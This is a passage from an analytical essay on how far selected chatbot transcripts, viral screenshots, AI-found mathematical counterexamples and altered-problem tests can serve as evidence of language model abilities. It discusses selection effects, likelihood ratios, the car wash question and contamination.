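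Several replies were also plainly untrue. LaMDA wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Lemoine himself remarked that it had told him about things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked how he could know that its feelings were real, it answered that its code contained variables for tracking emotions. He explained that nobody knew how to find such variables among its billions of weights.

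The software also selected among possible replies. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a newsletter article on the affair, the system gave its highest-rated response, so even an unedited log omits the lower-rated ones.

A Google spokesman told Business Insider, for its article *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims. This is useful because people in these disputes rarely report how many others have talked with the system. However, it only indicates how many people were persuaded, not how often the replies were persuasive. In a passage quoted in ZDNet's *Sentient?*, Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, said the episode justified their concern about "the seductiveness of bots that simulate human consciousness".

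The interview with LaMDA is almost no evidence of feelings, since training on human writing would lead to such replies whether or not LaMDA had any. It is slightly better evidence of skill with language. But people have long written about Zen koans and *Les Misérables*, which both came up in the interview, and nobody checked how close LaMDA's readings were to theirs.

### Eggs, unicorns and paint

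Bubeck and his Microsoft colleagues had early access to GPT-4, and much of their 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, relies on examples they chose. They asked the model how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on them. They also asked for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code, and got a crude but recognisable animal. When they deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to add it back, it placed the horn on the head. This second step is better evidence than the drawing, because the model could not have located the head in this particular picture by recalling another unicorn.

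The "Sparks" paper describes failures, including wrong answers to short sums, and admits that its approach was informal and that the team did not know what was in the training data. But readers cannot tell how many prompts the team tried and dropped. They also could not repeat the experiments, because the team used an early version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

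Geoffrey Hinton's favourite example is a puzzle about paint, which he put to GPT-4 on *60 Minutes* in October 2023. The rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted to know what to do so that every room would be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade.

GPT-4's answer is right, but a random guess would be right one time in eight, because Hinton can repaint or leave each of the three colours, which makes eight possible plans. Someone who tried ten such puzzles on a model that only guessed would have a 74% chance of at least one success to report, since 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. GPT-4 also gave the right reason, which a random guess would not, so the example is stronger evidence than the correct answer alone. It would be stronger still if Hinton had published twenty such puzzles with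 all of GPT-4's answers.

Hinton draws a large conclusion from such cases, telling a Las Vegas conference that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models", as quoted by R&D World. Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, complained that the programme had left out mimicry and reliability, and doubted that anything with "such a loose grip on reality" is all that intelligent. Reliability is a fair concern, but an existence argument needs only one good case, so unreliability does not refute it.

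The statistician Andrew Gelman's *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) mainly disputes Hinton's account of people, not his account of chatbots. Gelman thought that people do a lot of autocomplete-like association but also, with more effort, reason logically. On this view, a model could understand language much as people do most of the time and still lack that kind of reasoning. In *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, a student who debated Hinton at the University of Toronto told the university's news service that he was undecided because he was not clear what "understanding" meant, which a model's answer to one paint puzzle cannot settle.

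### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model has no real ability at some kind of task, but 1 answer in 100 happens to look brilliant. If 300 people try it once each, the chance that none of them gets a brilliant answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So there is a 95% chance that at least one person has something to post. On average, three people will, and the other 297 will have nothing worth sharing. As a rule of thumb, if an answer turns up once in *k* tries, about 3*k* tries give a 95% chance of seeing it.

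A likelihood ratio measures how strong such a post is as evidence that a model has some ability. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model has the ability, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model does not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. A reader multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio to get updated odds. The table below assumes that a model with the ability gives a brilliant answer 60% of the time, that a model without it does so 1% of the time (both figures are invented), and that the reader starts at even odds.

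| What the reader sees | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant answer to one question, chosen in advance and asked once | 60% | 1% | 60 | 98% |
| One person's best answer from 20 tries | almost 100% | 18% | 5.5 | 85% |
| The best answer from 300 people | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

The screenshot can be identical in all three rows. The person who posts it may be honest and may have asked only once, because the selection happens when social media users share striking answers and ignore dull ones. If all 300 people reported their results, the evidence would become very strong again. About 180 brilliant answers would suggest that the model has the ability, while three would strongly suggest that it doesn't.

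But selection can explain an impressive output only if there are enough lucky answers to select from. That number is roughly the chance of a lucky answer multiplied by the number of tries. If the chance is one in 10²⁰, and a billion people try a thousand times each, the probability that anyone succeeds is about one in a hundred million. An output that improbable is good evidence even after any amount of selection, provided that people can check that it is correct. Some mathematical outputs meet this standard, though chat about feelings never does.

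### The formula that went viral

On the evening of the 2026 World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about it and "my other close friend fable" for working during the match. The post had more than 20 million views within two days (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). It contained no conversation, and Monash Lens noted that week, in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, that nobody had made public how Alpöge prompted the model or what its output looked like. The post is terrible by the standards for judging transcripts, much worse than LaMDA, but it is far better evidence because it included the formula.

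The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position by formulas built from addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a constant other than zero, the map never merges points that are very close together. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that such a map never merges *any* two points, and that another polynomial map undoes it. Fable's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

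- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and others did the same in Lean, another proof checker. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

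A lucky guess is not a serious explanation. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree as high as 18. For it to be constant, roughly 1,300 of its coefficients have to vanish, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if each of those 360 could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Nobody knows how many would work, but Tao judged that brute force was highly unlikely to find such an example.

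The map also has a reason behind it. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it splits into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, and multiplication sends all three pairs to the same cubic. Tao shows that if the pairs satisfy one extra condition, multiplication sends neighbouring pairs to different cubics. He then shows that a well-chosen three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though he had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this step.

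It is unknown whether Fable found the map by reasoning like this. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) wrote that, apart from Alpöge's use of the model, it was "not at all clear" how he had found it. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, then showed how someone could reach a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI.

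The viral formula rules out luck, and it rules out recall about as well as anything can, since mathematicians had looked for a counterexample for decades without finding one, but it does not rule out help. Roytburg says Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem. Alpöge may have supplied the decisive idea, or Fable may have written a program that did the searching. Such a program would need a very good idea of where to look, and we can't tell from the post whose idea that was.

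### The unit distance problem

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, two months earlier, has a better-documented history. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a suitable square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) such pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent is slightly above 1, but the excess shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that any excess must shrink towards zero in every arrangement. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements for which the excess never falls below a fixed positive amount.

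In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the argument, simplified it and added their reactions. The excess in their version is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture because the conjecture says the excess must go to zero. They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people later improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, says that nobody intervened once the model had the problem. This answers the concern about human help, which the Jacobian post leaves open.

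The argument treats points as numbers. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. If a number *u* has length 1, adding it to any point gives another point one unit away, so a set with many such numbers available has many unit distances. The obvious generalisation is to pick one richer number system and take ever larger grids in it. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains that this puts people off because it gives Erdős's old bound whichever system they pick, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved through an endless sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, called a class field tower. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of letting the complexity grow but found it "a very scary dynamic".

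A sceptic can fairly call the model's construction a recombination of existing ideas. Alon and colleagues trace the main ones to three earlier lines of work in number theory, and Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. But those ideas came from papers written for other purposes, and the model had to balance several quantities against one another so that the count exceeded the limit. Knowing which words tend to occur near one another is not enough to do that. Recall cannot explain this correct answer to a problem that had been open for eighty years, so the strong parrot claim is false.

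The model may also have been lucky in a different way, by trying many ideas until one worked. Gowers took this possibility seriously. On a video call with Bubeck, he misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample without deep insight.

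Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, since someone without the hints would have to search through 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints means about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits means about a trillion. He guesses that the unit distance disproof needs only a short list of hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 solution of a related Erdős problem would need a much longer list.

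The model's written reasoning fits this picture of a search. Arul Shankar, who read it, says that the model ran quickly through a vast array of ideas and, once it reached the crucial one, worked towards the proof quite methodically. Human mathematicians also search through ideas, though they can't keep going for as long. This is different from drawing words at random until something impressive appears, because the searcher has to produce candidates that make mathematical sense and notice which one is working.

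There is also evidence that the result was repeatable. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the same problem to a system that coordinates many AI agents, using a different company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew the problem could be solved, which would have made it an attractive choice. Even so, a second success would be unlikely if the first had been a fluke.

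### What a correct proof leaves open

The unit distance disproof shows what one model can do, but it is very little evidence of how often models succeed. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, points out that readers do not see all the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems, of which they solve some portion. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of recent results, the choice of problems reflects which lists exist, notably the roughly 700 Erdős problems that Bloom has compiled. Nobody can therefore estimate a success rate from publicized successes alone, though the correct proofs are still correct.

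To avoid relying on selected successes, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave each to OpenAI's models in up to three passes, using stronger models for the conjectures that remained unresolved. The models produced 70 claimed counterexamples and 55 claimed proofs, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these on review. No experts checked them, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

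Reviewing models classified about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. Some exploited a carelessly stated conjecture, as when a model used a graph with a single vertex to refute a conjecture that was probably not meant to cover such graphs. Many of the failed attempts also looked impressive. They contained a median of five to eight proved statements, depending on the pass, and read as if a solution were close, but longer attempts were no more likely to lead to success on the next pass. The median cost of a pass was less than two dollars, so anyone can generate many attempts and publish the best.

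Suvrit Sra, a mathematician at the Technical University of Munich, has collected more than 15 counterexamples he found with GPT models over a year. In *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) he sets rules for admitting new ones. The conjecture must have been public before anyone looked for a counterexample, its conditions must stay unchanged, and others must be able to verify the result independently. These rules would improve most arguments about chatbots. Sra also mentions an allegation that a claimed AI disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is invalid because the system silently used an object the conjecture excludes.

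Machine checking helps a lot with errors like that, but it can miss other problems. *Automation Without Understanding*, a 2026 essay by Jun-Yong Park, describes an automated attempt to formalise the unit distance disproof in Lean. The attempt used placeholders for missing background theory, and the checker accepted them although they proved nothing. A later formalisation, in *Beyond the Library* (2026), runs to 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier results, which its makers compared by hand with the published sources.

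It is also often unclear what has the ability. The unit distance disproof came from one model working alone. The counterexample in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026), which settles a question about functions pieced together from polynomials, came from several GPT and Claude models working together. One agent assigned tasks, others reviewed arguments, programs checked the algebra, and the system kept a permanent record of failed attempts. Anthropic says that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and that the model needed two sessions and 31 million tokens of output to find a new lower bound related to it. These are achievements of whole systems, and someone who types a question into a chatbot and reads the first reply is using much less.

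Mathematicians disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. Mathew told Roytburg that people can check the Jacobian result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, told her that people understand a result once they have absorbed its central idea so thoroughly that they could reconstruct the rest themselves. That definition suggests testing a model by giving it only the central idea of a proof and seeing whether it can rebuild the rest or adapt it to a neighbouring problem. Park accepts that machines now do real mathematics, but calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity that people have to cultivate. He worries mainly about whether people will keep that capacity, which is a separate question from whether a model has it.

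Some of the doubts from that summer already look weaker. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said that the Jacobian counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". In August an internal Claude model settled a decades-old open question by showing that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, roughly a consistent way of using complex numbers as coordinates on it. In the 2025 debate with Bender, Bubeck had predicted that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough from a language model until they fully understood it, the Computer History Museum reports. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, mathematicians accepted this one because Claude had translated the entire proof into Lean.

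Whether a model has experiences is a separate question, and better mathematics does not help settle it. Lemoine wanted to know whether LaMDA felt anything. A model could disprove every open conjecture on Bloom's list without answering that kind of question, because checking a proof means checking its steps, and those are equally valid whether or not the system that wrote them has experiences.

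## What widely shared wrong answers can show

Critics of language models share screenshots too, usually of a chatbot failing at something very easy. The Reddit forum r/stupidAI is for sharing them. According to Bored Panda's *AI Is Not Doing So Well And Here Are 57 Hilarious Examples*, the forum's members take the mistakes as a sign that AI won't take over the world any time soon.

One genuine screenshot of a wrong answer can refute a claim about reliability, such as the claim that a chatbot never makes simple mistakes. But critics usually want to show something bigger, that a system which makes such a mistake can't reason at all. That inference works fairly well for people, since anyone who can do algebra can also count, but it works badly for language models because they don't acquire abilities in the order a school would teach them.

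### Glue, rocks and the letters in "strawberry"

In May 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of its American search results. People soon shared summaries that recommended using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, the programmer Simon Willison blamed a general tendency of language models to repeat unreliable text as fact. He had heard that companies privately call such bugs "screenshot attacks", because the biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot.

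The fullest study of these answers is *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025), an essay by the Cambridge computer scientist Advait Sarkar. It includes Google's explanation that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that satire was almost the only thing on the web that addressed the question. So the system did parrot, in the ordinary sense of repeating a source without recognising it as satire. This is good evidence that Google's product could not distinguish satire from advice in May 2024. We can infer very little from it about whether the underlying model could solve a new problem, because the search step had given the model satire to summarise.

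The "strawberry" mistake has a different cause. When asked how many Rs the word contains, several chatbots insisted on two, but the answer is three. A model receives text as tokens, not letters. It might get "strawberry" as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number that does not show the spelling. To count the Rs, it must have learned from other text how each piece is spelled. Someone who had only ever heard the word spoken would have a similar problem.

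### Why people ask for stupid answers

Sarkar focuses on the people who ask. People who type in the question about rocks want a silly answer that they can talk about, not advice on how many to eat, and a sensible answer would disappoint them. He therefore argues that the stupid answers are "correct" because they give users what they wanted. The joke also depends on an imaginary user naive enough to eat the rock, and Sarkar speculates that people partly recognise themselves in this user. Sharing also has more practical rewards, such as followers for the person who posts and advertising revenue for the websites that collect the best examples.

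If Sarkar is right about the motive, people are looking for failures and keeping the funniest, so absurd answers are subject to the same selection effect as brilliant ones. A BBC report in his collection likewise said that nobody knew how many searches Google's system got right, because correct answers are "less funny to share on social media".

Some screenshots are fake. MakeUseOf demonstrated this by printing a real ChatGPT conversation next to a doctored one, and estimated that the editing takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. It sensibly advises readers to run the prompt themselves, but a different answer doesn't prove that the screenshot was fake. Sampling may have produced another reply, or the company may have fixed the problem since.

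Sarkar reviews three ways in which people defend the systems:

- The mechanism makes the question unfair. On this view, asking a model to count letters it cannot see is like asking it to fry an egg.
- The answer is right in some other context. Chatbots used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, which is true of software versions and of dates in September.
- The source was bad, as with the glue and the rocks.

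He thinks all three move the blame to the user, who asked a meaningless question, left out the context or relied on a poor source. The second defence also explains less than it seems to, because adding context may not fix the answer and a trivial rewording sometimes does. One article he cites reported that putting "which one is higher" before the two numbers produced the right answer. If the model had been treating the numbers as software versions, the word order should not have mattered.

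Using a failure as evidence requires knowing its cause, because the cause determines where else to expect failures. A failure caused by how text is split into tokens should also affect spelling and rhyme, but not planning a journey. A failure caused by satire in the source material should go away when the user supplies the documents.

Sarkar advises researchers to stop using stupid answers as examples of bad AI behaviour in papers, talks and conversation. He describes a workshop presentation, supposedly about responsible AI, that was little more than a series of screenshots of such answers. He thinks these examples take time away from real harms and make the serious examples beside them look frivolous, and that researchers have better methods, such as red-teaming (methodically attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He does want people to keep studying the answers as a social phenomenon.

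This is good advice about rhetoric, but it goes too far as a rule about evidence, because the reason someone asks a question has no effect on how the model produces its answer. A silly question can also lead to a proper experiment, as the most famous one of 2026 did.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question he had put to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. He wanted to get his car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to this post and notes that it drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

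This example is much better evidence than "strawberry". The answer doesn't depend on spelling or an obscure fact. "Walk" is also the mistake the strong parrot claim predicts, since people who write about going 50 metres nearly always recommend walking. Models released before the post could not have learned the answer from the discussion that followed.

But the post shows only one answer from each of four assistants. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by Opper, a company that provides access to many models through a single service. Opper sent the question to 53 models with no other instructions, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper first asked each model once, and 11 chose "drive". It then asked every model ten more times.

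| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Several models' results differed between the two rounds. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the single run and wrong in all ten repeats. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time and then right in six of ten repeats. A screenshot of either model's first answer would have given a misleading picture of the model.

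Sonar also gave the wrong reason for its one correct answer, "drive". Its argument was that walking burns calories, producing food to replace them causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten repeats it gave much the same argument but answered "walk". A reader who saw only the word "drive" would have credited it with noticing that the car has to be there.

Ten runs are much better than one, but still few. A model that gives the right answer one time in ten has a 35% chance of scoring zero (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a model that is right three times in four will get a perfect score about 6% of the time. So "never" and "always" in these results mean something closer to "seldom" and "usually".

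### Ten thousand people

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. Opper had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". In the ten-run results, 46 of the 53 models did worse than that (Wunderlich's article reports 48, but its figures give 46).

Some of the wrong answers probably came from people tapping a button without reading, but that is unlikely to explain all of them. If everyone who read the question had chosen "drive", 57% of the participants would have had to pick at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers. Presumably quite a few people saw "50 meters", thought of walking and answered too fast.

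Nobody would conclude that those people don't know how a car wash works or can't reason. A critic who draws that conclusion about a model from the same mistake needs further evidence, such as the model's failure to correct itself when it has time to think. The critic could cite the 33 models that got it wrong ten times out of ten as evidence of more than a slip, but the human figure comes from many people answering once each, so it doesn't show how often one person would repeat the mistake. For the same reason, GPT-5's seven out of ten is not really the same result as 71.5% of people, although Wunderlich compares them.

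Opper also benefits commercially from a test that most models fail without help. Wunderlich's article goes on to recommend giving models better context, and Opper sells a product for doing that. In its favour, the company published the data from every run.

### What a wrong answer can mean

A wrong answer doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability to give the right one. At least one of the 33 models that scored zero could reach the correct answer, although Wunderlich writes that it "isn't accessible to them". Jo tested that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, separately with the distance changed to 100 metres. It got 0 out of 20 with no instructions, and 17 out of 20 when Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. The instructions contained no information about cars, so the model already had what it needed and wasn't using it.

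The written answers suggest how this happens. The model had described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. That description then served as context for the rest of the answer.

Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the model had failed without instructions, it corrected itself 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 17 out of 20 because, as Jo acknowledges, the question practically gives the answer away.

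A follow-up by Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a short prompt, the model was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the steps inside the long prompt of a job interview coaching product. With one user profile the model got 0 out of 20, and with another it got 6 out of 20. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained correctly that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state a conclusion before working it out. That is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways, and Jo did not test that instruction by itself. Either way, a screenshot of a product's wrong answer may reflect instructions that the user never sees.

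Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked on a larger scale for knowledge that models have but don't use. They wrote 1,145 questions in which numbers distract from the fact that a plan cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues disclose that they kept the questions that had made a model fail, which in effect automated the search for the kind of mistakes people share as screenshots. As they say, the score therefore does not estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary use.

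Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but don't apply it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, then asked about the physical facts directly. More than 90% of the answers were right. The experiment did not test whether models have the relevant knowledge when they miss the problem completely, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in 31% of its answers.

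The question may also be unclear. It omits the car's location, and a person might walk to a car wash to buy supplies or ask about prices. In one of Opper's later tests, an answer recommended walking on the assumption that the user wanted to "buy a wash" or use the equipment. In one condition of Jo's first study, the prompt included the details that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered "walk" in 14 of 20 runs, so missing information about the car explains at most some of its failures.

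A weaker model or a faster setting can also cause the wrong answer. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failures typically come from smaller models or from models with "thinking" switched off, so that they answer without writing out intermediate steps. A retest by Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, partly supports him. On 3 May, Horrocks asked a slightly reworded version of the question once with thinking off and once with it on. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. GPT-5.2 is therefore another model that could reach the right answer despite scoring zero in Opper's test.

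The four failures with thinking off were worded identically. Horrocks suspects that one system produced them under four names, in which case they count as one failure.

Size and thinking time don't fully explain the results, though. In Opper's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Horrocks found that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode, but a smaller Qwen model passed with thinking on or off.

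Finally, the person marking the answers can make mistakes. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive". It classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so every version of the prompt scored 0%. Jo noticed the error and rewrote the program.

These results pose problems for both sides. Many models did give the stock answer about short distances, as the strong parrot claim predicts. But that claim is hard to reconcile with Claude Sonnet 4.5's switch to the right answer after instructions that mentioned neither cars nor distances. Users who need a dependable assistant have reason to worry in either case, because a model that has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it can still tell them to walk to the car wash.

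### When the question becomes famous

A test question loses much of its value once people discuss it online. Developers collect training text from the web, including discussions that contain the question and its answer, so later models may recall that the answer is "drive". Developers may also train a model on the question deliberately. The presence of test questions or their answers in training data is called contamination.

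Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, said that people who try the car wash question at home will find it no longer works, because it is on Reddit and "it's been learned". That was too confident, since 21 of 51 answers were still wrong in Horrocks's May retest of twelve model families. Opper later put up a website where visitors can ask several models the same question at once. In one undated session, titled *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 answered "drive" and GPT-5.5 answered "walk". GPT-5.5 also answered "walk" in another Opper session but "drive" in a third, where only Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk". These are too few runs to estimate a success rate, and none of the sessions included Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample.

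The newer models may not have seen the answer, since developers finish collecting training text some time before a release. So a wrong answer from GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it failed to learn from the publicity. A right answer from Claude Opus 4.8 is also hard to interpret, because the model may have worked the problem out or the problem may have been in its training text. Horrocks found that Anthropic's models passed cleanly when they could decide how long to think, but he could not rule out that exposure to the question had influenced their training.

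Chatbots that search the web can find a published answer without new training. In one Opper session, all six models chose "drive", and Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited web pages about the "car wash test" in support. It added that most AI models fail the test and that humans instinctively know to drive. In Opper's earlier test, Sonar Pro had answered correctly in four of ten runs, mostly by arguing from calories and emissions. The new answer is better, but the model could have copied it from an article about its earlier mistakes.

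Recognising a famous type of question can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Horrocks saved the intermediate steps that DeepSeek R1 wrote in April. In them, the model reached the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle with a twist and switched to "walk". In May it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer. With only one run on each date, we can't tell whether an update fixed the problem or random sampling produced a different answer.

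The usual remedy is to change the question. Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a joke well known enough for people to suspect companies of training for it. Willison (2026) describes occasionally checking for this by asking for other animals riding other things. A model that had only practised pelicans should draw those noticeably worse. The car wash question allows a more precise check, because an experimenter can vary the distance and the purpose of the trip separately to see which affects the answer, as *The Model Says Walk* (2026) does.

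## Tests that alter familiar problems

Suppose a model correctly answers a school problem in which Lena buys 4 bags of 6 apples and eats 5 apples. It may have calculated that 19 are left, or it may have recalled the answer from its training data. A researcher can learn more by changing the numbers to 7 bags of 8 apples, with 9 eaten. The reasoning is the same, but the answer is now 47, so recalling the old answer no longer helps. If the model was relying on recall, it should do worse on altered problems than on the originals, and some of its wrong answers should match the original answers.

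Rewording a problem or changing the names in it should not affect the answer, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model depended on the familiar version. Changing a decisive fact should change the answer, and two versions of a question that differ in one such fact are called paired items. A model will find it hard to pass both by repeating a familiar answer, because the same answer cannot be right for both.

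All of these tests assume that the altered problem is as clear as the original and about as easy. Most disputes over their results are about that assumption.

### School problems with new numbers

An early example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), gave models counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as adding in base nine instead of base ten. Models did substantially worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary versions, though they did not fail completely. The obvious objection is that doing worse in base nine does not show that models add by recall, since people also find it harder because they have hardly practised it.

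*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on school maths problems with the details changed but the same rules for solving them. The team, at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of such problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. Conditions on the slots kept the answers sensible, for instance by making sure that a division left no remainder. The team then generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 new sets of 100.

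Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the training data. They also hypothesised that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Yet they described the drop in scores as negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

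They also emphasized how much scores varied from one set to another. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much easier than others. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) responded to the paper the following month in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, calling for more careful statistics, especially in areas such as "reasoning" that lack precise definitions.

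Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment on 20 of the open models. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty in their reanalysis and tested whether the new versions lowered the odds of a correct answer. The drop was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models.

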